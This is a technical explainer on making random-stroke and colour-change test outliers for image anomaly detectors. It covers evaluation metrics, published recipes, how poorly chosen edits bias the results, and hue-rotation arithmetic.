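# Random strokes and colour changes as test outliers for anomaly detectors, and the bias they can introduce

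## Why test anomalies are made, and what they are meant to represent

An anomaly detector scores each input by how much it differs from normal data. Banks use detectors to check card payments, hospitals use them to check scans, and factories use them to check photographs of products. Developers usually train a detector only on normal examples, because anomalies are rare and nobody can list in advance every form they will take. Their rarity also makes detectors hard to test, because a test needs anomalies.

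Researchers therefore often make their own test anomalies. They take ordinary images, draw random lines over them or shift their colours, and measure how well the detector separates the altered images from unaltered ones. A stroke outlier is an image with one or more random lines or marks drawn over it. A colour-change outlier is an image whose colours have changed while its shapes have stayed the same. Both are artificial outliers, which are test inputs that someone has deliberately altered or generated to count as anomalous. A natural anomaly arises in the world or in ordinary data collection. Many papers use strokes and colour changes, but their settings differ, so there is no single standard benchmark. How well a good score on these outliers predicts performance on natural anomalies depends first of all on what the altered images are meant to represent.

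### From a factory camera to a number

An anomaly detector in a factory may be trained only on photographs of sound parts, then used to pick out dented and dirty ones. MVTec AD, a collection of industrial photographs, is set up this way. It covers 15 kinds of object and texture, with 3,629 defect-free images for training. *Deep One-Class Classification via Interpolated Gaussian Descriptor* (2021) reports that the test images show 467 sound items and 1,258 defective ones, with more than 70 types of defect.

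One common anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. After training on images of defect-free parts, it should rebuild such parts well and defects badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. Normal behaviour follows some distribution with density p⁺(x), and anomalies are the inputs where p⁺(x) is at or below a small threshold. An inlier is an input drawn from that distribution. In nearly every application p⁺ is unknown, so the developer uses a finite sample from it to build the detector's score s(x) as a stand-in.

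An operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold τ and flagging every input with s(x) ≥ τ. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed anomalies. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. For example, a fraud team that can investigate only 50 alarms a day needs a different threshold from a clinic that must not miss a disease. Researchers who compare detectors rarely know how much each error matters, so they prefer measures that don't depend on a single threshold.

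The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of inliers falsely flagged, across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random inlier, with ties counted as half. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Suppose three sound parts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three defective parts score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. That makes nine pairs to compare:

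| | Inlier 0.1 | Inlier 0.3 | Inlier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outlier 0.6 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Outlier 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, and 7.5/9 is about 0.83.

Unlike AUROC, a second measure, FPR95, uses a fixed threshold, set to accept 95% of inliers. FPR95 is the share of outliers that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better. These outliers are called false positives because the convention treats "normal" as the positive answer. With three inliers, accepting 95% means accepting all three, which puts the threshold just above 0.6. The detector then also accepts the outliers at 0.4 and 0.6, which are two of the three defective parts, so its FPR95 is 2/3 even though its AUROC looks respectable.

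Replacing the outlier that scored 0.4 with a more obvious one that scores 0.95 raises the AUROC to 8.5/9, about 0.94, and lowers FPR95 to 1/3, even though the detector is the same. Both measures depend on the set of outliers as well as the detector, so whoever chooses the outliers strongly influences the result.

The proportion of outliers in a test also matters, though less obviously. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5 however rare the outliers are, which makes AUROC easy to compare across tests. But Ruff and colleagues caution that it can look too good when anomalies are very scarce. If one part in a thousand is defective, a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 1% still sends about ten sound parts to the inspector for every defective one.

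### Where test anomalies come from

Ruff and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by three sources of anomalies: held-out classes, synthetic generation and labelled real cases.

Using held-out classes as anomalies takes almost no work. For instance, *End-to-End Convolutional Activation Anomaly Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and treats each digit in turn as the normal class and the other nine as anomalies. Researchers use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, the same way. No one has edited the images, so they contain no traces of an editing program. But other classes may be poor substitutes for the anomalies that occur in an application. On a screw production line, for example, most anomalies are defective screws, and other kinds of object are rare. Ruff and colleagues add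 that such a test can leave out simple low-level anomalies, such as image noise.

With artificial edits, the tester can decide how many outliers to make, know which pixels changed, and strengthen an edit step by step while keeping the original image fixed. Making thousands of outliers also gives a very stable estimate of the detector's error rate. But the characteristics of real anomalies may be unknown or hard to imitate. In that case, the tester gets a precise estimate of how well the detector finds artificial edits, which may differ from how well it finds real anomalies.

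Ruff and colleagues consider labelled real anomalies the ideal case. An expert can mark the exact pixels at fault, as in MVTec AD. But such collections are slow to build and contain only faults that have already happened and been noticed, while the anomalies that occur in use may vary more widely and more subtly. A detector can also score well on real anomalies for the wrong reason. One simple detector that Ruff and colleagues tried on MVTec AD's wood images did well while reacting to the grain of the wood rather than the stain on it.

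Each source leaves a different gap, so many papers use all three. *Anomaly detection using Diffusion-based methods* (2024) combines altered digits, held-out CIFAR-10 classes and MVTec AD's defects, and *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a similar mixture. This is sensible as long as readers look at the results for each source separately. An average over all three has no clear meaning, because it depends on how many data sets of each kind are included.

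### Artificial outliers before images

Researchers made artificial outliers for tables of numbers before they made them for images. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) reviews this work, including a 2001 paper by Fan and colleagues on network intrusions. Fan and colleagues wanted to catch kinds of attack that nobody had yet seen. They took real records and replaced the value of one attribute with another value from the data, making more of these altered records around rare values. Other researchers drew points uniformly from a box around the normal data. Another group of methods starts from a genuine record and moves it away from its neighbours, for example by adding random noise. Adding strokes or changing colours is similar to this last group, because it alters a real image so that it differs from those the detector was trained on.

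Most of this early work used artificial outliers to build detectors, either as a second class for a classifier to learn from or to tune the settings of a detector that had only normal data. An outlier used this way is useful if it helps put the boundary in the right place, even if nothing like it ever occurs. A test outlier, however, has to represent something that could occur in use, because otherwise the score on it doesn't show how well the detector will work there.

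Steinbuss and Böhm measured how much the difference between artificial and genuine outliers can matter. On 16 tabular data sets, they trained support vector machines, a type of classifier that fits a boundary between groups of points. They trained each classifier with artificial outliers from one of 11 recipes, then tested it on outliers from all 11 and on the outliers already labelled in the data. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is roughly the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. When they took the median over the recipes, the mean score was 0.38 on artificial outliers and 0.21 on genuine ones.

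Their explanation is that most artificial outliers are easier to detect. Points drawn from a uniform box tend to land far from any normal record, and their mean was 0.65. But one recipe that added a small amount of uniform noise to genuine records had a mean of 0.05, far below that of genuine outliers, possibly because many of the resulting points were barely outliers. Two other recipes had means of 0.20 and 0.21, almost the same as genuine outliers. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because two sets of outliers can be equally hard on average but cause quite different detectors to fail.

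There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to images. The data were tables with between 5 and 166 columns, whereas an image has thousands of pixels with a great deal of structure among them. The term "genuine" is also used loosely, because most of the data sets were classification sets in which one class was labelled "outlier", so the comparison is largely between artificial outliers and held-out classes.

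In their survey, Steinbuss and Böhm advise matching artificial outliers to whatever is known about real ones. A system administrator with a rough idea of how faults are distributed, for example, should pick the recipe that most resembles them. If nothing is known, they suggest a general recipe that spreads points evenly over the whole space, and perhaps a variety of other recipes too. But in their own results, the evenly spread outliers were among the easiest, with a mean of 0.64, so a tester who knows least about the real anomalies would end up with one of the more flattering tests.

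### Changes of content and changes of appearance

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Image researchers often distinguish two kinds of change that can cause this. In a semantic shift, the content changes, as when a dog appears among cats. In a covariate shift, the content stays the same but the appearance changes, as when the same cat is shown in fog or under a yellow lamp. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) describes the core task of OOD detection in semantic terms, as recognising inputs whose content differs from every class the system knows.

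Both semantic and covariate shifts can be real anomalies. A carpet with a cut in it is still a carpet, but the cut is what a factory inspector wants to find. Ruff and colleagues call this a low-level sensory anomaly, as opposed to a semantic one, and they count both as anomalies. Pixel distance does not determine whether an image is anomalous. In their example, a white cat is closer in pixels to a dog of similar colour than to other cats.

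Whether a changed image counts as an anomaly depends on the application. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) study detectors that meet new lighting, poses or backgrounds after training. They count a normal object under new conditions as normal, so a detector makes an error if it ranks that object with the anomalies. One of their tests trains on MNIST zeros and then moves to MNIST-M, where the digits appear against colourful photographic backgrounds. A zero there is still normal, although nearly every pixel has changed. In a test from *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), however, colour is part of what defines normal. The data are MNIST digits in seven colours, and normality is defined by combinations of colour and digit, so a familiar digit in the wrong colour can be an anomaly.

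Researchers disagree about whether even small geometric edits can make an image anomalous. When Cao and colleagues generated varied copies of normal training images, they left out shearing (slanting the image) and translation (sliding it sideways or up and down), reasoning that these might turn a normal image into an anomalous one. Yet a well-known set of alterations meant to preserve an image's content includes both edits.

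### One set of altered digits, two opposite labels

Mu and Gilmer (2019) built MNIST-C by applying 15 corruptions to the MNIST test images, including fog, blur, slanting, stripes, and a superimposed zigzag or dotted line. They wanted to test whether a digit classifier would still read the images correctly, so they made each corruption strong enough to trouble the classifier but weak enough that a person would still see the same digit, which they checked by eye. A simple neural network read 99.22% of the clean digits correctly and averaged 91.21% across the corruptions. It read 98.09% of the digits with a dotted line correctly.

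In this test the right response to a dotted line is to ignore it. A seven with a line across it is a seven.

A year later Ruff and colleagues trained detectors on clean MNIST digits and tested how well they separated the corrupted images, now treated as anomalies, from the clean ones. *ADBench* (2022), a large collection of anomaly-detection data sets, adopted the same labels, and *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* still uses them in 2026. *Anomaly detection using Diffusion-based methods* describes one of the corruptions, dotted lines, as mimicking degraded handwriting. They may, but that doesn't establish whether a handwriting reader should reject a degraded page or just read it.

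*OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien, 2025) went back towards the original idea. It treats the corruptions as a domain shift, a change of conditions that the detector has to cope with, and defines anomalies by which digit the image shows. A detector that reacts strongly to any stray mark but hardly at all to the shape of the digit would score very well in the tests of Ruff and colleagues and poorly in this one. Neither group has made a mistake, but they tested different abilities with the same altered images, so a reader who saw only "AUROC on MNIST-C" could not tell which ability was tested.

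ImageNet-C, the photographic counterpart of MNIST-C, has also been reused to test detectors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced it, with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, to test whether image classifiers keep working on degraded photographs. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) put four of those corruptions, at the highest severity, into BROAD, a benchmark of inputs for a detector to flag. Their reason is that when an image is badly degraded, it may be easier to raise a warning than to give the right answer.

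Guille-Escuret and colleagues also score the corrupted images in two ways. The first expects the detector to flag every corrupted image. The second measures how well the detector separates corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong from clean images that the classifier gets right. The choice can matter a great deal for mild edits. If the detector were meant only to catch the errors of Mu and Gilmer's simple digit classifier, about 98 of every 100 dotted-line images would not need flagging, because the classifier still reads them correctly.

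### Deciding what the edit stands for

Steinbuss and Böhm point out that, in all such cases, an artificial outlier placed in a gap in the training sample may be perfectly normal relative to the true distribution, even though it is an outlier relative to the sample. For example, if a factory photographed its parts only in the morning, its training data contains no afternoon light. An edit that imitates afternoon light will then differ from the training data, and the detector may well give it a high score. Counting that score as a correct detection would reward the detector for a false alarm.

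Before drawing a line or changing a colour, the tester has to decide which real event the altered image represents and whether the detector should flag it. A thin dark line across a photograph of a sound metal part could represent a scratch, which the detector should flag. It could also represent an inspector's pencil mark that washes off later, in which case the image belongs among the inliers and a high score counts against the detector. Or it could represent a hair on the lens, which the detector should flag even though the camera needs fixing rather than the part. Similarly, a shift towards brown could represent an ageing lamp or an overheated coating. The pixels can be identical whichever event is meant, so analysing the edited images afterwards can't show which one the tester intended. Once the tester has chosen the scratch, they can base the line's width, contrast and possible positions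 on real scratches.

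## How to make stroke outliers

A program of about fifteen lines can draw strokes on thousands of images in a few minutes. Choosing its settings takes longer, because they determine which real mark a stroke resembles and sometimes whether it is visible.

### The procedure

The program below draws straight strokes. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour image has three such values per pixel.

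```
start a random number generator from a recorded seed
repeat
    image = copy of the source image
    n = random whole number from 1 to the maximum
    for each of the n strokes
        start = random point in the allowed area
        direction = random angle from 0 to 360 degrees
        length, width, colour, opacity = random values from their ranges
        a = opacity × line(start, direction, length, width)
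        image = (1 − a) × image + a × colour
    image = clip(image, 0, 1)
    mask = pixels where image differs visibly from the source
until the mask covers an acceptable share of the image and the object
save the image, mask, seed, settings and name of the source image
```

The function `line` gives each pixel a weight *a*, which is 1 on the stroke, 0 off it, and between 0 and 1 along the edges if the tester wants them smooth. The program then blends the stroke's colour into the image by adding *a* × (colour − *p*) to each pixel's original value *p*.

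The source images should be inliers that the detector did not see in training. A detector may give unusually low scores to images it was trained on, and its scores on altered copies of them would then reflect that training as well as the stroke. *StRegA* (2022), which describes a system for finding anomalies in brain scans, used altered scans from a held-out set of healthy brains for its tests.

Varying the number of strokes shows how much marking the detector needs before its score rises. The minimum needs to be at least one, because an image with no strokes is an ordinary inlier mislabelled as an outlier. Many stroke generators come from research on inpainting (filling in missing parts of an image), and their ranges often start at zero, since an occasional image with no hole does little harm to an inpainting network. For instance, the generator in *Large Scale Image Completion via Co-Modulated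 Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) picks between 0 and 20 strokes and then adds some rectangles.

If strokes can start anywhere in the frame, they test whether the detector responds to a mark anywhere in the picture. To test whether it responds to damage to the object, the tester has to keep the strokes on the object.

A stroke's direction matters when the normal images share a main direction. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to treat pictures of trousers as normal, then mapped which parts of other garments raised its anomaly score. Horizontal parts raised it, because trousers run vertically. On those images, a horizontal stroke would probably be easier to detect than a vertical one along a trouser leg, so a test with only horizontal strokes could overstate how well the detector finds marks in general.

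A stroke's length and width determine how much of the image it covers and what it looks like. Long thin strokes resemble scratches and hairs, and short wide ones look more like stains. Varying only the width shows how thin a mark the detector can still find.

Colour sets the mark's contrast with the surface underneath, and opacity sets how much of that surface shows through. Papers write the blend in different ways. *DiffusionAD* (2023) trains a detector on artificial marks, and its opacity parameter β is the share of the *original* image in the marked area. A β of 0 therefore gives an opaque mark, whereas an opacity of 0 in the program above gives no mark at all.

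Smooth edges test whether a detector can find a stroke without a sharp boundary, which may otherwise reveal the edit. They also make the stroke's size less definite, because the outermost pixels change only slightly, so the program computes the mask from the finished image instead of the intended outline.

Clipping keeps pixel values in the range that an image file can store. The blend above never leaves that range, but some recipes add a value to each pixel instead, and clipping can then remove most of a bright mark on a bright surface. For example, adding 0.4 to a pixel at 0.9 gives 1.3, which clipping cuts to 1, so the pixel changes by only 0.1.

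The saved mask lets the tester check whether the detector reacted to the stroke or to something else in the picture. Another researcher can use the seed to redraw the same strokes. A later version of the drawing software may produce different pixels from the same seed, so it is safer to keep the finished images too.

To make a curved stroke, the program draws a chain of short lines, each starting where the last one ended and turning by a random angle. *Free-Form Image Inpainting with Gated Convolution* (2018) introduced a version that several later papers borrow. Its four settings are the maximum number of corner points, line length, brush width and turning angle. The strokes imitate the marks a person makes when using an eraser tool on a photograph, so that a network can learn to fill the hole.

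Deng and Li adapted this algorithm in *Self-supervised Anomaly Detection with Random-shape Pseudo-outliers* to train a detector for brain scans. Their brush turns roughly 180 degrees at each step, so the lines overlap into a solid, irregular patch, closer in shape to a tumour than a scribble would be. On images of 128 by 128 pixels, the brush makes 8 to 32 moves, each 8 to 24 pixels long, with a width of 4 to 16 pixels.

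### Published recipes and what they were for

The best-known stroke outliers are the zigzags and dotted lines in MNIST-C. Each has a random orientation, and an "exponential kernel" controls the brightness of each straight segment, which probably means the line fades towards its edges. Mu and Gilmer class both as physical modifications, meaning marks that could plausibly be on the digit itself. The widths and lengths are only in the code, not in the paper. They also made a plain straight line but left it out of the main set, which they chose for variety.

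Mu and Gilmer released the finished images as two fixed files, one with the 15 chosen corruptions and one with the 16 left over, so everyone who downloads them tests on the same pixels. The pytorch-ood library's documentation, *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.mnistc*, presents this classifier test as a benchmark for OOD methods.

The Line Overlay recipe paints parallel lines across the whole picture. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) used it to study image embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise an image. They altered photographs in 30 ways, including Line Overlay, and trained small networks to tell from the embedding alone which alteration, if any, an image had undergone. In a second experiment, they varied the lines at random and tested whether the small networks could still recognise lines that were thinner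 or thicker than those in the training images.

These lines cover much of the picture. If the stated distance between lines is measured from centre to centre, the fixed version paints 4 of every 20 pixels, or 20% of the picture. If it is measured from edge to edge, the share is 4 of every 24, or about 17%. In the random version, the widest lines at the closest spacing cover 67% if measured from centre to centre and 40% if measured from edge to edge. Such a grid is almost certain to cross the object, but few natural anomalies look like it, apart from faults in a screen or scanner.

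Researchers developed two related recipes, which add irregular blobs, to train detectors. Collin and De Vleeschouwer (2020), in *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections*, used an autoencoder with shortcuts that carried fine detail past the compression step. When trained on clean images alone, it learned to copy its input, defects included, so they added an artificial mark called Stain to the training images and trained the network to return the clean version. A stain is an ellipse in one random shade of grey, with an uneven border drawn as a smooth curve through 20 points. The border is uneven because the network overfitted to regular ellipses.

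Collin and De Vleeschouwer then tested the autoencoder on the real defects in MVTec AD. The mean AUROC was 0.62 without artificial marks, 0.77 after training with a mark called Scratch (a single curve between two random points) and 0.89 with Stain. Stain gave more useful reconstructions than Scratch even for a bottle defect that looked more like a scratch. A training mark therefore does not need to resemble the faults the detector will meet, although a test mark does. Deng and Li likewise did not intend their patches as an estimate of what real lesions look like.

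The other blob recipe is confetti noise, which Liznerski and colleagues used to train a detector for MVTec AD. It scatters coloured blobs over a normal image, so the change is local, like a defect. They had been using unrelated photographs as example anomalies, but those are little help when the anomalies are small defects in a familiar object. Their paper doesn't give the sizes or number of blobs, so anyone repeating the recipe has to look in the code.

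| Recipe | What it draws | Settings in the paper | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag, dotted line (Mu and Gilmer) | One broken or zigzag line | Random orientation | Testing digit classifiers |
| Line Overlay, fixed (Rashtchian and colleagues) | Horizontal lines | 4 pixels wide, 20 apart, dark red (101, 0, 0 on a scale to 255) | Studying image embeddings |
| Line Overlay, random (Rashtchian and colleagues) | Parallel lines in one random direction and colour | Training: 5–7 pixels wide, 18–24 apart. Testing: 3–10 wide, 15–30 apart | Studying image embeddings |
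| Stain (Collin and De Vleeschouwer) | One irregular ellipse in a random grey | Axes 1–12% of the image's shorter side | Training a detector |
| Scratch (Collin and De Vleeschouwer) | One curve in a random grey | Straight, wavy or square-root path between two random points | Training a detector, for comparison with Stain |
| Confetti noise (Liznerski and colleagues) | Coloured blobs | None | Training a detector |
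| Random-shape patch (Deng and Li) | A solid patch of overlapping brush lines | 8–32 moves, 4–16 pixels wide | Training a detector |

None of these recipes was originally made to test anomaly detectors, but two medical examples come closer. *StRegA* cut tumours out of 20 real scans and laid them over 20 healthy ones to test detectors, so only the tumours' placement was artificial. *COIN* (2024), a method for outlining abnormal regions in medical scans, used blurred round blobs in the kidneys as a benchmark for its design choices. The program starts with blobs of a fixed size, then stretches, scales and rotates them for variety.

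Knowing a recipe's purpose also helps to avoid testing a detector on the marks it was trained with. Mu and Gilmer's classifier correctly classified 91.79% of zigzag digits after training on clean digits only, and 99.05% after further training on zigzags. Similarly, a detector trained on stains may do well on a test made of stains, but that would be little evidence of how well it detects other marks.

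### One stroke on a small image

An MNIST image is 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in total. A horizontal stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels long covers 60 of them, or 7.7%. A stroke of the same length would cover 2.6% if it were 1 pixel wide and 12.8% if it were 5 pixels wide.

A second stroke of the same size adds less than another 7.7% if the two overlap. When they cross at right angles, they share a square of 9 pixels, so together they cover 111 pixels, or 14.2%. Strokes that run off the edge of the picture also lose area. Counting the pixels in the mask is therefore better than adding up the intended sizes.

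A width in pixels means little without the size of the image. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the same 60-pixel stroke covers only 0.12%. It would have to be 24 pixels wide and 160 long to cover 7.7%. Stating sizes as a share of the image, as Collin and De Vleeschouwer did for Stain, avoids this problem.

The covered area does not measure contrast. MNIST digits are white on black. Suppose the 60-pixel stroke crosses a digit, with 15 pixels on pure white and 45 on pure black. The table shows the results for four kinds of stroke.

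| Stroke | Pixels that change | Share of the image | Change per pixel | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, opaque | 45 | 5.7% | 1 | 45 |
| Black, opaque | 15 | 1.9% | 1 | 15 |
| Mid-grey, opaque | 60 | 7.7% | 0.5 | 15 |
| White, 20% opacity | 45 | 5.7% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The last column shows the squared reconstruction error of an ideal autoencoder, which rebuilds the clean digit exactly. This error is proportional to the stroke's area and to the square of its contrast. The grey stroke changes four times as many pixels as the black one but produces the same error. Lowering the white stroke's opacity to 20% cuts its error to a twenty-fifth, with no change in area. Real autoencoders are less exact, but Collin and De Vleeschouwer likewise found that defects with little contrast left only small errors.

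The same black stroke, covering 7.7% of the image, can change nothing or erase the digit, depending on where it is placed. If it falls in the empty margin, all 60 pixels are already black and the image stays the same. If it runs straight down a numeral 1 that is 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, it covers the whole digit.

Inpainting researchers often group their masks by how much of the image they cover. *MAT* (2022) reports results separately for two sets of test masks, one with up to 9 strokes and another with up to 4, along with rectangles. *Free-form Video Inpainting with 3D Gated Convolution and Temporal PatchGAN* (2019) groups masks by coverage and also separates long thin curves from thick round shapes. A stroke test can also separate thin shapes from thick ones, because a detector that finds a thick blot may miss a hairline of equal area.

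### Strokes that fail to make a useful outlier

A stroke that matches its background puts an inlier in the outlier set. This is common when the colour is random. If the surface is an even mid-grey and the program picks any shade from 0 to 1 with equal probability, about one opaque stroke in ten will be within 0.05 of the surface's shade, a difference that is easy to overlook.

Such strokes lower the best score that any detector can get. Let q be the share of outliers whose stroke changed nothing. If their source images are typical inliers, each of them has only an even chance of scoring above a random inlier, so the highest AUROC that a detector can expect is

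(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

If the strokes leave a fraction q = 0.1 of the outlier images unchanged, a detector that finds every visible stroke gets an AUROC of about 0.95. Its FPR95 is about 0.095, because it correctly accepts 95% of the unchanged images.

The program can redraw strokes that are too faint, but it has to check the right pixels. Deng and Li discard an altered image if its largest difference from the original is below a small threshold. As they describe it, this check comes before the mask confines the alteration to the patch. One of their alterations multiplies every pixel by a random factor, which leaves black pixels black. If the patch lies on the black background of a brain scan, the image could therefore pass the check because of changes in the brain, which the mask then removes, leaving the finished image identical to the original. This only adds a few wrong labels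 in training, but in a test it would lower the scores of good detectors, so the program at the start of this section compares the finished image with the source.

Redrawing also makes the test easier, because it removes the faintest marks, which are the hardest to detect. If real scratches are sometimes faint, a strict threshold will make the detector look better than it is. The tester should therefore state the threshold and how many strokes it removed.

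A visible stroke can still miss the object. If a metal part fills 30% of the frame and starting points are equally likely everywhere, about 70% of strokes will start on the background. A mark there represents a hair on the conveyor belt rather than a scratch on the part. It may also be easier to detect, since a plain background varies less between normal photographs than the part does. *DiffusionAD* avoids this by keeping only the portion of each random mask that overlaps the object. For textures such as carpet, which fill the frame, it uses a random portion of the image instead. *COIN* restricts its blobs to one of the kidneys. Restricting marks to the object requires an outline of it, and an inaccurate outline will leave some marks on the background.

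Large strokes have the opposite problem, because they can hide the object. Inpainting research needs large holes, and the video masks just mentioned cover up to 70% of the frame. A detector that flags an image with most of the object hidden may be responding to the missing object, so the result doesn't show whether it can find a scratch. As the vanished numeral 1 shows, the tester has to limit the share of the object that a stroke covers as well as the share of the image. For small objects, this rules out stroke widths that would be harmless on larger ones.

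Some strokes turn one normal image into another. Many people write a 7 with a short bar through it, so a horizontal stroke in the right place produces an ordinary 7. A slanted stroke can turn a 1 into a passable 7, which is also normal if the detector's training set contained all ten digits. A stroke can also look like a seam on leather, a dark line in wood grain or a printed rule on a label. The mask shows a large change in each case, so no threshold on size or contrast will catch these images. Someone who knows the normal images has to look at a sample of the outliers, preferably mixed with unaltered images and without labels. If that person accepts some of the altered images as normal, the test should not penalise the detector for accepting them too.

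Even well-placed strokes represent only anomalies that add a visible mark. Researchers who need other kinds now tend to use generative models. *ASBench* (2025), a comparison of methods for making image anomalies, describes these models as the mainstream approach because their textures look more like real defects. *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis* (2025) says that simple edits of normal images need few resources and are easy to control. It also describes a 2026 method by Wang and colleagues that blends real defects from one kind of product into photographs of another, at a matching scale and only on the object.

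Some anomalies involve no surface damage. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) uses a generative image editor that follows written instructions to alter photographs of normal products. For example, the editor removes the wall between two compartments of a pushpin box, or takes a nut out of a bag of screws so that only one remains. The remaining parts are undamaged, but the contents break a rule about what the box or bag should hold. Painting over the nut with strokes would hide it but leave a painted patch, which a detector could flag without being able to tell that a nut was missing.

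## How to make colour-change outliers

To make a colour-change outlier, the tester applies a rule that turns each colour in an image into another. This can alter every pixel while leaving all the shapes in place, whereas a stroke marks part of the image. Most rules take a line or two of code. But the same rule can change one image a great deal and another hardly at all, and it often changes brightness as well as colour.

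### Hue, saturation and brightness

Image files usually store a pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue (RGB). These numbers mix colour with brightness, so raising red by 50 makes a pixel both redder and brighter. Programs often convert the pixel to HSV (hue, saturation and value) to edit colour separately from brightness.

Hue is a position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation measures how vivid the colour is, from 0 for grey to 1 for a pure colour. Value is a rough measure of brightness. If M is the largest of the pixel's three numbers and m the smallest, then

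value = M

saturation = (M − m) / M

and the formula for hue depends on which number is largest:

| Largest number | Hue in degrees |
|---|---|
| Red | 60 × (G − B) / (M − m) |
| Green | 120 + 60 × (B − R) / (M − m) |
| Blue | 240 + 60 × (R − G) / (M − m) |

If the result is negative, the program adds 360. A grey pixel's three numbers are equal, so M − m is zero and the pixel has no hue, but most software records its hue as 0.

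HSL is a similar system with the same hue, but it replaces value with lightness, (M + m)/2, and defines saturation differently. If the tester changes only the hue, M and m stay fixed in both systems, so HSV and HSL produce the same picture. The choice between them matters if the tester also changes saturation or brightness.

### Rotating the hue

Hue rotation moves every colour in the image by the same angle around the wheel. For each pixel, the program

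1. converts RGB to HSV,
2. computes new hue = (old hue + offset) mod 360,
3. converts back to RGB with the old saturation and value.

The "mod 360" wraps the angle around, so a hue of 300° plus an offset of 120° gives 60° instead of 420°.

For example, a red pixel with RGB (200, 50, 50) has a hue of 0°, a saturation of 150/200 = 0.75 and a value of 200. Adding 120° to the hue makes the pixel green, and converting back to RGB gives (50, 200, 50).

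Programs store hue on different scales, so the units of a shift need checking. For 8-bit images, the OpenCV library stores hue in steps of two degrees, from 0 to 179. Adding 120 on this scale rotates the hue by 240° and turns the red pixel blue.

Rashtchian and colleagues, whose line overlays appeared among the stroke recipes, used a more general formula in their study of image embeddings:

new hue = (old hue × scale + offset) mod 360

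With a scale of 1, this only rotates the hues. The fixed version adds 64°, and the random version picks an offset between 60° and 300°. Since adding 300° is the same as turning back by 60°, every random rotation moves each hue by at least 60°. A tester who wants to find the smallest colour change a detector can flag would also need smaller offsets, such as 5°, 10° and 20°.

Larger scales spread similar hues apart. With a scale of 20, hues that were 1° apart end up 20° apart, and an 18° range of reds covers the whole wheel. The random version uses scales from 8 to 32, positive or negative. One of the fixed versions, with a scale of −32 and an offset of −4, moves a red at 0° to 356°, which still looks red, and a red at 5° to 196°, a greenish blue. A smoothly shaded red surface can therefore break up into bands of unrelated colours. A detector could pick up these bands as a texture without having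 learned which colours are normal, so the results for scaled and unscaled hues should stay separate.

Rotating the hue of a grey pixel has no effect. Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues (2021) had to account for this in *Efficient Anomaly Detection Using Self-Supervised Multi-Cue Tasks*, where they trained a detector to recognise hue rotations. They designed the score to give more weight to large colourful areas, because otherwise images with little colour would have received high anomaly scores for that reason alone.

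The angle alone is therefore a poor measure of severity. A 120° rotation changes a pixel's three numbers by a total of 2 × (M − m), which is 300 for the red pixel but 10 for a pixel of slightly warm steel, such as (125, 120, 120). The same angle can thus change one photograph thirty times as much as another. The tester can record the average change per pixel alongside the angle, and discard or relabel images in which almost nothing changed.

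### Why a change of hue also changes brightness

HSV's "value" stays fixed during a rotation, but it is a crude measure of brightness. A better approximation to how bright a pixel looks is luma, a weighted sum that many programs use to turn colour images into greyscale:

luma = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Green has the largest weight because people see green light as brighter than red or blue light of the same strength. The 120° rotation raises the luma of the red pixel (200, 50, 50) from 94.9 to 138.1. A model that converts every image to greyscale can therefore detect this "hue-only" edit.

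Averaging brightness over the image can hide the problem. Suppose a red apple (200, 50, 50) hangs among green leaves (50, 200, 50). The apple has a luma of 94.9 and the leaves have a luma of 138.1. After a 120° hue rotation, the apple is green with a luma of 138.1, and the leaves are blue with a luma of 67.1. In greyscale, the apple has gone from darker than the leaves to lighter. If the apple and leaves filled the right proportions of the photograph, its average brightness would hardly change.

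To hold luma constant, the program can measure it before and after the rotation and subtract the change from all three channels. Because the luma weights sum to 1, shifting every channel by the same amount changes luma by that amount and leaves the hue unchanged. In the example, the program subtracts 43.2 from each channel of (50, 200, 50) and gets (6.8, 156.8, 6.8), whose luma is again 94.9. The saturation rises from 0.75 in the original red to 0.96 in the green. To preserve saturation as well, the program can instead multiply the channels by 94.85/138.05, which gives about (34, 137, 34).

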